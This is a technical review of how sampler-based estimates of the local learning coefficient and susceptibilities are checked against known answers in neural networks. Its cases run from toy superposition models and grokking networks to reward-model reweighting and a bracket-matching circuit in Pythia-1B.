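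The teacher-student test could address the question that predictions and agreement cannot settle. One would draw a teacher network of the same architecture from the prior, use it to label the CIFAR-10 images, and check whether HMC from a random start reaches the teacher's training loss. The test would take about as much compute as the original experiment. Because the labels would be unrealistic, a pass would be only partly reassuring, and a failure would be much more informative.

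### How recent samplers are checked

Researchers still test new samplers for Bayesian neural networks against exact answers on simple models and by predictive scores on large ones. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of SGLD that moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount at each step. The minibatch gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so a very large gradient can't move the chain far in one step. If the gradient is so large that the probability would exceed 1, the algorithm caps the probability at 1, which introduces some bias.

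Their paper's test case with a known posterior is Bayesian linear regression with 50 parameters, where the posterior is exactly Gaussian. As the step size increased, SGLD's error in the posterior covariance grew rapidly, while the new sampler stayed stable at every batch size. They also used a one-dimensional target with several peaks and added artificial noise with occasional extreme values. SGLD again failed first. For larger problems, including sentiment classification with a language model, they compared predictive performance.

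The regression test checks the code and the effect of minibatches well. But its loss is an exact parabola in every direction, so it has none of the flat directions or crossing valleys that make LLC estimation difficult. A small ReLU teacher like the one with 521 parameters would add nonlinearity and the symmetry between neurons, and it is small enough that the test could be repeated even hundreds of times.

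## Small trained networks whose workings are already understood

Most networks people want to study learned from real data, so no teacher network supplies an exact posterior draw. But researchers have found out by other means how a few small ones work. The known answer is usually less precise than a number. It may be when a network switches to a new solution, how several solutions rank from more to less degenerate, or what each component does.

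An estimate that recovers an event must change when the event happens and stay fairly steady otherwise. One that recovers an order must rank the solutions correctly, and one that recovers roles must be similar for components that do the same job and different for those that don't. An estimate can pass any of these checks for the wrong reason, for instance because a sampling error changes at the same moment as the event. Null controls are therefore important. These are runs without the structure, so they should give no signal.

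### Six features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a tiny network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions. Its output is

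ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a random size between 0 and 1.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Six arrows can't all be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so the inputs interfere, and negative biases suppress the interference. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth has length zero. In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a regular hexagon. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon in which the output for the sixth input has a bias of 1/12, the average value of that input.

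The LLC of each of these solutions is half its number of parabolic directions. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the output, so the 6-gon has 17 parabolic directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its negative bias can also move slightly without changing the output, which removes three more directions and lowers the LLC to 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the positive bias makes the output sensitive to all three directions again.

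| Solution | Loss | Derived LLC | SGLD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high, and two exceed the upper bound of 9, which is half the parameter count. The way the chains were selected may have contributed to the error. Chen and colleagues ran ten chains per solution and discarded any that spent more than 5% of its samples below the loss of its starting point. Such chains tend to give low estimates, so removing them raises the average.

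They also estimated LLCs for 15 types of solution with four arrows, which have higher losses. The estimates ranged from 0 to 6.2, and they report that the order agrees with theory. However, they had tuned the step size by hand for each group of solutions, and the steps for the most degenerate group were 100 times smaller than those for the 5-gon and 6-gon. By a rough calculation, with steps that small, a direction of typical curvature would need most of the 10,000-step chain to settle. Chains that are too short give low estimates, so this error alone would put the most degenerate solutions at the bottom of the ranking.

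With the same settings for every solution, the order was again correct, but some estimates were negative because chains escaped to solutions with lower loss. This error too favours the correct order, because the solutions with the highest loss are also the most degenerate, and chains that start there can reduce their loss the most. The comparison between the 5-gon and the 6-gon is better evidence than the longer ranking because it used one step size and the values for both have been derived.

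### Transitions in training and in the posterior

When Chen and colleagues trained the network from a point near a four-arrow solution, the loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus matched the losses of known critical points, so the loss showed which solution the network had reached. The LLC estimate jumped at each drop. Part of the jump could again come from sampling chains escaping to lower loss, since the loss has less room to fall after a drop.

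They also tested an event that theory predicts without any training run. For n examples, the share of the posterior near a solution depends mainly on

n × loss + LLC × log n,

which is called the free energy, and the solution with the lower value gets the larger share. With few examples the 5-gon wins because of its lower LLC, and with many the 6-gon wins because of its lower loss. From the derived values, Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should happen at about 600 examples. They then sampled the whole posterior with NUTS, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and classified each sample by the number of corners in its polygon. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

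The check is convincing because the prediction came from derived numbers and the classification didn't use the loss. But it tests NUTS on the full posterior, whereas LLC estimates come from SGLD chains that stay near one solution. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon also never appeared in the training runs, so a transition in the posterior does not necessarily occur in training.

### The same transition in 20 runs

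Chen and colleagues chose starting points that made transitions likely. In 2026, a forum user trained 20 copies of a similar network with the same settings but different random seeds to see how often the textbook transition occurs. That transition was a late jump in the effective rank of W (roughly, the number of dimensions it uses) from about 1.81 to 2.00.

Only five of the 20 runs showed a clear plateau followed by a jump, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49% for the true share. In those five runs, the LLC estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at random moments of the same run. The estimate did not mark the earlier emergence of the features, at around step 700.

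The same author then measured how much the LLC estimate drifted over training at several levels of sparsity, the fraction of the time that an input is zero. The drift was about three times larger at a sparsity of 0.3 than at the standard 0.7, even though the transition can occur at 0.7 but not at 0.3. At 0.3 the network keeps just two features, one for each dimension, and there is no superposition.

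The author concluded that drift doesn't reliably show when a circuit forms, which seems right, but it doesn't follow that the sampler failed. Even a perfect sampler could show more drift at sparsity 0.3 than at 0.7. A network at 0.3 still has to learn its two features, and a correct LLC could change a great deal while it does so. Inputs are also active 70% of the time instead of 30%, which makes the loss more than twice as steep in a typical direction, and steeper directions add more to a localized estimate.

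The elevation at a clean jump held up because the comparison is between moments in one run, with the same data and sampler settings. But it is a weaker result than matching a derived value at an identified polygon, and it rests on about five runs.

Tests that use phase transitions need a firm definition of a transition. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy models of superposition to see whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. A transition was any stretch in which the smoothed training loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. The fitted line sloped upward, but it sloped downward with a simpler detection method, and Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

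### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. Small networks that learn it from a fraction of all possible sums often show grokking. They fit the training examples early, do badly on the others for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. Researchers have reverse-engineered the algorithm in some of these networks, but two recent studies of the local learning coefficient (LLC) used only the accuracy curves as independent knowledge.

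Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 and estimated the LLC before and after grokking for the 168 that grokked. The hypothesis was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The data sloped downward with a lot of scatter, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis. But the formula as written predicts an upward slope when the inverse temperature is positive. The 332 networks that never grokked could have served as a null control, but Lakkapragada did not compute their LLCs.

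Nobody has derived the LLC of these networks, so Lakkapragada's estimates cannot be checked against a known value. The same paper includes two models whose LLC is known. One is a two-layer linear network of width r between 100 inputs and 100 outputs, whose LLC is r(200 − r)/2. The estimates followed a parabola with coefficients about 13% too small. That is a reasonable result, but the grokking experiment used different sampler settings, with larger steps, stronger localization and chains a quarter as long.

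The other model is a polynomial of degree d. Its LLC estimates were below the expected value, and further below when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, so the LLC is exactly half the number of coefficients. This rules out Lakkapragada's explanation that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval. The localization is a better explanation. High powers of x look very similar between −1 and 1, so most combinations of coefficients have almost no effect on the loss. With 500 examples and γ = 1, the quadratic formula of Ji and colleagues gives an estimate below 10 even at degree 1,000, where the LLC is 500.5.

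*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives a formula for the LLC of networks with squaring activations. For a network that has learned the general rule of modular addition, the formula becomes K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden neurons. In the experiments, the final LLC estimate grows linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. But the number of weights, 3pK, also grows linearly with both, and half that number differs from the formula by only 0.6% at p = 53. This scaling test therefore can't distinguish the LLC from a parameter count.

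The paper treats the estimates' absolute values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale, and counting directions shows why they couldn't match the formula. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, which corresponds to 161,792 directions in which the loss rises like a parabola, each contributing one half. The training set had about 1,124 examples with 53 outputs each. When the network fits them almost exactly, the training loss can rise this way in at most about 59,600 directions, one for each output. The estimates used only the training loss, so even ideal sampling would give no more than about 29,800 from these directions.

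Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC estimate clearly rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen examples went up. The paper's interpretation is that the network moved from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one, but its formulas don't predict the fall. For the memorising solution they give a value between about 2,800 and 27,100, well below 80,896. The two values aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, but this leaves no derived value for the LLC before or after the fall.

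The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure that sums the curvatures in all directions, rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the end of grokking. Afterwards the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace rose. The paper takes this as a sign that curvature alone misses some of the degeneracy. But the quadratic formula could produce the same pattern, because it caps each direction's contribution at 1/2, while the trace has no cap. If a few directions got steeper and many others flattened out, the trace could rise while the LLC estimate fell, even on an exactly quadratic loss.

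### Dead units

Some structures in a trained network have a local coefficient that can be calculated exactly, even though the whole network's can't. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, looked for dead units, which are hidden neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero. If both sets of weights are scaled up from zero in proportion to a small number t, a squared-ReLU unit's contribution to the output grows as t³, with one factor of t from the outgoing weights and two from the activation. The loss then grows as t⁶, so this direction has a coefficient of 1/6, like the one-weight loss w⁶.

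Shirodkar's own method works without sampling. It moves the weights a distance t along the dead direction, measures how quickly the network's output probabilities become sensitive to further movement, and estimates the power of t from the slope on a logarithmic plot. On networks with planted dead units, it returned powers of 2, 3 and 4 for three activation functions, as the theory predicts. On a squared-ReLU transformer trained on modular addition, it returned 2.99.

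SGLD gave a less tidy picture on the same kind of transformer:

| Weights that the sampler could move | Estimate | R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, settings tuned for it | 116.7 ± 2.2 | 0.99 |
| Whole model with a different activation, same settings | 157 ± 57 | 1.30 |
| One feed-forward block | 147 ± 2 | 0.99 |
| One dead unit | negative | |

The settings that worked for one network failed on another with a different activation function. R-hat indicated a problem there, but not with the estimates for the single block and the whole model, which are hard to reconcile. On a quadratic loss with fixed settings, freezing some of the weights can only lower the estimate, yet the estimate for the block was higher than the one for the whole model. Either the settings differed, the loss is far from quadratic, or at least one of these stable-looking estimates is wrong.

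Shirodkar found no settings that worked for the dead unit. The value of 1/6 is for one direction, while the sampler moved all the unit's weights, so its estimate isn't strictly of the same quantity. But that difference can't explain a negative estimate, because no LLC can be negative. The trained weights were probably not a minimum of the loss that the sampler uses. Weight decay may be the reason, since it shrinks weights throughout training and can hold a unit at zero even if turning it on would slightly reduce the training loss.

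Another of Shirodkar's experiments, a comparison of seven optimizers, contained an accidental null control. One optimizer had reduced the scale of a feed-forward block's input to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the block no longer responded to the data. That block's median LLC estimate was 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the working blocks. The sampler therefore detected a dead block, though not a single dead unit.

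Across the same seven optimizers, the block estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with an effective parameter count that Shirodkar computed from approximate curvatures without sampling. The absolute values could differ widely (756 and 65 for one optimizer), but the correlation suggests that much of the ranking reflects ordinary curvature.

In a larger comparison of 18 saved models, seven were excluded because their estimates were negative or their R-hat was above 1.1. Shirodkar tuned the step size and localization separately for each model, which was necessary to get usable estimates but makes them harder to compare.

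### Attention heads with known jobs

Researchers can often tell what an attention head does by looking at which words it attends to and which predictions get worse without it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used heads identified this way to test whether estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can separate heads by function.

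The refined LLC measures the volume of low-loss weights for one component while the rest of the network stays frozen. To estimate it, one runs SGLD as usual but updates only that component's weights. One can also compute the loss on one type of data, such as computer code, to measure how much the component matters for that type.

The network was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. To classify a head, Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across a sample of 100,000 texts. They then checked automatically which kind of pattern explained most of these predictions, and inspected the results by hand. Two heads attended to the previous token (a word or piece of a word) and one to the current token. Two were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The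 other eleven mostly stored multigrams, common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

They estimated each head's LLC throughout training and grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the types of head. Two heads chosen at random from the eight in the second layer would be the induction heads one time in 28. In the first layer, random groups of the right sizes would match the types one time in 168. Second-layer heads with higher final estimates also tended to store more multigrams.

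The clustering needed the whole curve because the final values alone didn't confidently separate the types. Wang and colleagues don't trust the absolute values, but they expect the order of the heads to be right. Their evidence for this comes mainly from other models. Hitchcock and Hoogland later found that plain SGLD's curves for attention heads change with the step size, so the grouping may also depend on the sampler's settings.

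The two methods are less independent than they seem. Replacing a head's output and perturbing its weights both show how strongly the loss depends on that head, so a head with a large effect could stand out in both for the same reason. Wang and colleagues do report that the refined LLC consistently did better than several measures based on curvature.

Predictions about new data give stronger evidence. Code contains many repeated names and symbols, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on ordinary text, and the heads that store multigrams uncommon in code to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads also had almost the same estimate on ordinary text but clearly different ones on code. Wang and colleagues then examined which of the network's predictions depended on each head, and found that the head with the higher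 estimate on code was more involved with punctuation and special characters.

In another case, the estimates led Wang and colleagues to something they hadn't yet classified. They computed the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall on this text. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that these heads were doing less to predict simple multigrams because they had begun to support heads in the second layer. They tested the idea on sentences with nested brackets by cutting the connection from the first-layer heads to one second-layer head. Cutting it began to hurt the predictions at about the point in training they expected.

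### Dictionary features and random directions

None of the tests on attention heads used a component with no function as a control. Two researchers included such a control in an exploratory test on GPT-2 small, an older language model. They compared 500 features from a sparse autoencoder with 500 random directions in the same layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions in a model's internal activity, each active on only a few inputs. If the model uses these directions in its computation, LLC estimates should differ between the two groups.

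For each direction, they defined a new loss as the average squared change in the activity along that direction, after thresholding, when the model's weights change. This loss is zero at the original weights, so they are an exact minimum. This removes a difficulty in most LLC estimates on trained networks.

The average estimate was 60.7 for dictionary features (standard deviation 15.2) and 21.9 for random directions (standard deviation 2.5). The best single cutoff misclassified 0.4% of the directions, or four out of 1,000. A second version, which measured the effect on the model's output instead, gave averages of 52.7 and 47.8 and misclassified 8.5%.

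A simpler metric did about as well as the better version of the LLC metric. The researchers took the 16 inputs on which a direction was most active, replaced its activity with the average value, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. This metric misclassified 1% of the directions. The difference between four and ten errors could be due to chance, especially since the researchers chose each metric's best cutoff on the same data. The simpler metric needs no sampler, so there is little reason to prefer the LLC for this task. However, the two metrics were only moderately correlated and may measure different things.

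Random directions are a useful null control, but they can differ from dictionary features in how much activity varies along them. If activity along one direction varies twice as much as along another, the squared loss for that direction is about four times as large. The larger loss leaves the true LLC unchanged but raises an estimate made with localization. The researchers scaled all the directions to the same length, which doesn't equalise how much the activity varies. A stricter control would rescale the activity along each direction to the same variance before sampling, to see whether the gap between 60.7 and 21.9 remains.

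## Physical data whose governing parameter is known

The tests so far compared samplers' results with something known about the network, such as its LLC, the weights that generated its labels or what its components do. Researchers can also use data with known structure. Physical systems suit this well because a single control parameter, such as temperature or density, often governs them, and a simulation can produce training data at any value of that parameter.

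The estimate to check is then the susceptibility, which measures how a posterior average responds to a small change in the data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for neural networks. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field.

### A response computed from fluctuations

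Let h be the control parameter and Lʰ(w) the average loss on data generated at h. Choose a quantity A(w) that depends on the weights, such as the loss on some dataset. Its average over the tempered posterior is

∫ A(w) exp(−nβ Lʰ(w)) φ(w) dw / ∫ exp(−nβ Lʰ(w)) φ(w) dw,

and the susceptibility χ is the derivative of this average with respect to h, divided by nβ.

Write L′(w) for the rate at which the loss changes with h while the weights stay fixed. Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of −nβL′(w) inside the integral, which contributes −nβ × (average of A × L′). Differentiating the denominator contributes +nβ × (average of A) × (average of L′). Dividing by nβ gives

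χ = −[average of A × L′ − (average of A)(average of L′)] = −Cov(A, L′).

So a single sampling run at one value of h is enough. One records A and L′ at each step, and the susceptibility is minus their covariance.

The formula holds in a one-weight example where the loss is (w − h)²/2, A is w, and the localization is centred at zero. The posterior mean is nβh/(nβ + γ), so χ = 1/(nβ + γ). At h = 0, L′ is −w, so the formula gives −Cov(w, −w) = Var(w), which is also 1/(nβ + γ). If a short chain's variance has reached only 4% of the target variance, its estimate of χ is 25 times too small.

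One can also approximate the covariance with little compute and no sampler. If the samples stay so close to the trained weights that A and L′ are nearly linear, and spread with the same variance s² in every direction, the covariance is approximately s² times the dot product of the gradients of A and L′.

### Percolation on a lattice

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), Rohan Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on states of a 16 × 16 lattice. Each site is occupied independently with probability h. They kept only the states that percolate, meaning a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from the bottom row to the top. They drew h uniformly between 0.35 and 0.6. The network predicts the sites one at a time, row by row from the bottom, and receives h as an input.

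Here the derivative L′ is the covariance, over states, between the number of occupied sites K and the network's loss on the state, divided by h(1 − h). This follows because a state's probability is proportional to hᴷ(1 − h)^(256−K), so the logarithm of its normalized probability changes with h at a rate of (K − average K)/(h(1 − h)).

Hitchcock and colleagues first took A to be the loss at h itself. The estimated susceptibility was negative for h below roughly the training mixture's mean of 0.475 and positive above it, and it shrank toward zero over training at every h. They conclude that the network was at first best adapted to data near this mean and later became calibrated over the whole range.

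The shrinking occurs because the loss at a given h has almost no slope once the network is close to optimal there, so the covariance loses its leading term. The sign is harder to explain. The covariance formula holds A fixed and measures only how the weights respond, so χ is not the slope of the loss as h varies. If it were, the loss would fall until h = 0.475 and then rise, which would explain the sign.

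That response can have the opposite sign. A simple example, ignoring the percolation condition, is a model with one weight that gives every site the same probability p of being occupied. Raising h in the data pulls p up. If p is already above h, this increases the loss at h, so to leading order χ is positive when h is below p and negative when h is above p, the reverse of the observed pattern. The real network takes h as an input and may behave differently, but nobody has derived its crossing point in advance.

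A better test would be to move the mean. Making the density of h in the training mixture proportional to exp(10h) instead of constant raises the mean to 0.522. If the crossing marks the mean, it should move to 0.522 too.

### Critical sites and the retraining test

Most sites have little influence on whether a state percolates, and they dominate the loss. To isolate percolation, Hitchcock and colleagues defined a critical site as one that must be occupied for the state to percolate, given the sites that the network has already seen. To check an occupied site, one empties it and fills every later site. If the state no longer percolates, the site was critical. (The paper's appendix states this last condition the wrong way round.)

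They then counted only the loss at critical sites in L′. The resulting susceptibility was positive at every h and larger at small h throughout training. They took this to mean that data with small h make percolation easier to learn.

To test the prediction, they retrained the network on mixtures weighted toward small or large h. They gave each network the lower eight rows of 16,384 states, let it generate the other eight, and measured the height of the tallest cluster. The test states were the same for every network, with h spread uniformly over its range. The networks trained mostly on small h learned percolation faster than the one trained on the uniform mixture, and those trained mostly on large h learned it more slowly.

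Comparison with a known value like 0.475 can reveal an error of a few percent, provided that theory predicts that value. The retraining result confirms only a direction, which a sampler with distorted covariances could also get right. But that result wasn't known beforehand, and it shows that the estimate was useful for choosing data.

### Would a simpler measure have done?

Hitchcock and colleagues compared the critical-site susceptibility with three quantities that need no sampling. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, so it did not suggest that small h would be better. The size of the loss gradient was noisy and gave no consistent order.

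The third was the dot product between the gradient of the loss at h and the gradient of the loss at critical sites. It ordered the values of h consistently throughout training, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate, and its curves were less clearly separated. Someone looking only at the order could probably have made the same prediction.

Even this comparison may understate what gradients can do. Under the linear approximation, the dot product that corresponds to the susceptibility uses the gradient of L′ at critical sites, not the gradient of the critical-site loss. One could also make a prediction without a network, by counting critical sites. States with small h should have fewer alternative paths, so more of their sites should be critical, and each state would then provide more information about percolation.

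### Collisions between grains

If a system has no natural control parameter, we can create one, h, by choosing a function ψ(x) of the state and multiplying each state's probability by exp(hψ(x)). At h = 0 the data are unchanged, and L′ is the covariance between ψ and the loss over the data.

Hitchcock and colleagues did this for a simulation of 64 particles that fall and collide in a box. They trained a transformer with 433,000 parameters to predict the state a short time later, and took ψ to be the total force of all collisions. They sampled only the weights of the attention heads, because in this architecture only the heads pass information between particles.

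The susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning data with more collisions would have raised the average loss. It then quickly turned negative, just as the network's error on colliding particles dropped sharply. When all the weights were sampled, the susceptibility stayed flat.

The error on colliding particles gives independent evidence of when the network learned to handle collisions, so this is a check on timing. It is weaker than a check against a known number, and the flat result for the full network shows that it depends on choosing the right component. The architecture gave a good reason to choose the heads, but in a less familiar network it might not be clear which of two conflicting curves to trust.

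### Retraining language models

Baker and colleagues had already used retraining to test susceptibilities in a small language model. They estimated the susceptibility of each attention head to individual tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. It did so in all four training runs, although it explained less than 2% of the variance in either layer.

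In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the estimates to choose training data. They gave the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit zero, one, two or four times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting. The induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight, and formed earlier and more strongly with extra weight. The result is clear, but a simple search for repetition might have worked too, because many of those tokens continued repeated sequences.

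The second experiment is more informative because the prediction came true for the wrong reason. Transformers were trained to recognise properly nested brackets, on data where counting opening and closing brackets also gave the right answers. On test sequences that separate the two rules, a network that checks nesting scores near 1 and one that only counts scores near 0. The average over 100 networks was 0.310.

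Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design two sets of extra examples. The first was meant to raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and did. All 100 networks retrained with it learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. The second was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and the nesting solution's by more. Retraining still shifted the average score in the intended direction, to 0.497, so only the LLC measurements showed that the second set had not changed the LLCs as intended.

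Retraining also involves assuming that ordinary training responds to data in the same way as the posterior, which a check on the sampler can't test. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that susceptibilities are averages over a posterior around fixed weights, whereas continued training can respond differently. The paper also points out that the framework doesn't cover whether the response is reproducible. Repeating the retraining with several seeds tests reproducibility.

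### Removing style bias from a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) reports the largest intervention test so far. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this with pairs of answers in which the style favours the correct answer (Easy), neither answer (Normal) or the wrong one (Hard).

Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of answers with known preferences. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's average loss on the three splits. They used these estimates, called susceptibilities, to calculate the smallest reweighting that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

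Accuracy on the Hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. The table gives the changes in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the style again favours the correct answer.

| Reweighting | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Harmless questions, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three splits | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 | −44.1 |
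| Same, with 2,112 pairs reset to normal weight | −10.9 | +14.6 | −1.4 | −13.3 |
| Three splits in each of five subject areas | −5.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 | −1.7 |
| Length only (one run) | −41.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 | |

The researchers chose the target and strength of the reweighting after comparing several options on both benchmarks, so the gain on the Hard split is not a blind prediction. The second row is better evidence. To explain the collapse on harmless questions, they looked for training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The reweighting had greatly reduced the weight of these pairs. Restoring their original weights reversed about two-thirds of the drop on harmless questions without reducing the gain on the Hard split.

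The length-only baseline does much worse on the Easy split and on RewardBench 2, but it is also a much stronger intervention. The researchers matched it to the scale of their own weights without tuning it, and they acknowledge that a gentler version might do better.

The weights calculated for the 9B model also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 ± 1.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights therefore reflect something about the data that isn't specific to one network, though much of the benefit disappears in another model family.

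The size of the effect is not a test of the theory, because at the strength used, the linear formula predicts that the loss on the Hard split will fall by about 2, while random guessing has a loss of only 0.69. *Patterning in Practice* therefore uses the formula only to predict the direction of the change.

### What the tuning leaves open

For the lattice and the particles, Hitchcock and colleagues tuned the step size, inverse temperature and localization strength by inspecting loss traces, and rejected settings if the traces were unstable or strongly autocorrelated, or if the chains levelled off at different losses. They used the same settings for every stage of training. None of these criteria involves the susceptibility, so they couldn't have tuned the sampler toward the answer they wanted. They did not study how much the results depend on the settings.

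A rough calculation suggests that this matters for percolation. Each of the 12 chains ran for 10,240 steps, and only the last 512 counted. With the adaptive sampler, the effective step size was at most 10⁻⁴. In any direction with a curvature below about 0.8, the chain needs more than 512 steps for its position to decorrelate, so the covariance within one chain misses part of the variation. Averaging the 12 covariances doesn't restore the missing part, because each one measures variation around that chain's own mean. Pooling the samples before computing the covariance would recover some of it.

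The reward-model sampler has a different weakness. With nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, the data constrain a direction more tightly than the localization does only if the curvature in that direction exceeds about 167. In nearly all directions, the samples are probably just Gaussian noise around the trained weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0045. Ji and colleagues saw the same problem in Pythia-1B.

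If the losses are close to linear over such small distances, these susceptibilities are little more than dot products of gradients. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Calculating the weights from gradients alone and retraining with them would show whether the sampling contributed anything.

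## A bracket-matching circuit in a billion-parameter language model

Ji and colleagues discovered how far SGLD can move a large model's weights while testing the sampler against a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation. They first identified the circuit in Pythia-1B by intervening on the network, then compared it with LLC estimates and related measurements at all 154 public checkpoints from the model's training. They describe this as the first such comparison in a pretrained language model.

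### The bracket task

A Dyck language consists of correctly nested strings of brackets, such as ( [ ] ). The main experiments used four types of bracket, nested at most 16 deep. Pythia-1B read part of a string and predicted the next token, and Ji and colleagues scored it only where a closing bracket came next. The correct token closes the most recent bracket that is still open, so after ( [ ] it is a closing round bracket.

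A simple algorithm solves this task with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes the top one at each closing bracket, so the top bracket always gives the answer. The depth of the stack, the type of bracket on top and the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket have exact values at every position. Researchers can therefore check whether a network represents them.

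That check isn't enough, because a network can represent a quantity without using it. Even before training, a linear readout from an early layer explained 86% of the variance in depth, although an untrained network can't match brackets. To establish how the trained model matches them, one has to change its internal activity and measure the effect on its predictions.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. Its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors (77%) were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

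### Finding the circuit without geometry

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block (MLP), which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero in turn, which is called zero-ablation. They also took a model with components ablated and restored them one by one until it recovered 80% of the original contrast, the gap between its scores for the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. From attention patterns, linear readouts and tests of single connections, they then assigned roles to 26 components:

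| Role | Components (layers numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| Read the current bracket | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1–5, three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find which type to close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13–15 |

To test these roles, they found 24 directions in the model's internal activity that represent the contents of the stack. Removing these directions from the outputs of the stack-updating components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. In the components that write the answer, removing three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets cut accuracy to 39.3%.

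This evidence is strong and doesn't depend on LLC estimates or the shape of the loss. But the circuit has no sharp boundary. An appendix lists 11 heads that find the type to close, and one of the five in the table isn't among them. Roles also shift during training. Of three heads in layer 7, one contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and the third at the end. So for most comparisons, Ji and colleagues used the effect of ablating each component at each stage instead of a fixed list of members.

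### The region where predictions are preserved

Nothing in SGLD guarantees that its samples give almost the same loss as the trained weights, so Ji and colleagues defined a region explicitly. Changed weights lie inside it if they meet four conditions:

- The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when two distributions are identical, is at most 0.02.
- The loss changes by at most 0.1.
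- Accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical (root-mean-square) size.

The conditions must also hold at half and a quarter of the displacement.

They then ran plain SGLD on five single components and on the full model, at four stages of training, with two chains each, for a total of 48 chains per choice of settings. The standard settings were γ = 100 and nβ = 636 (n/log n for the 5,475 scored positions). Each chain had 160 steps. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the full model's loss at the end of training (1.38 before sampling).

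| Settings | Displacement ÷ typical weight | Chains ending inside | KL divergence | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Standard, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Weak (nβ = 1.77, γ at most 0.1) | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| Strong localization (γ = 10⁶) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

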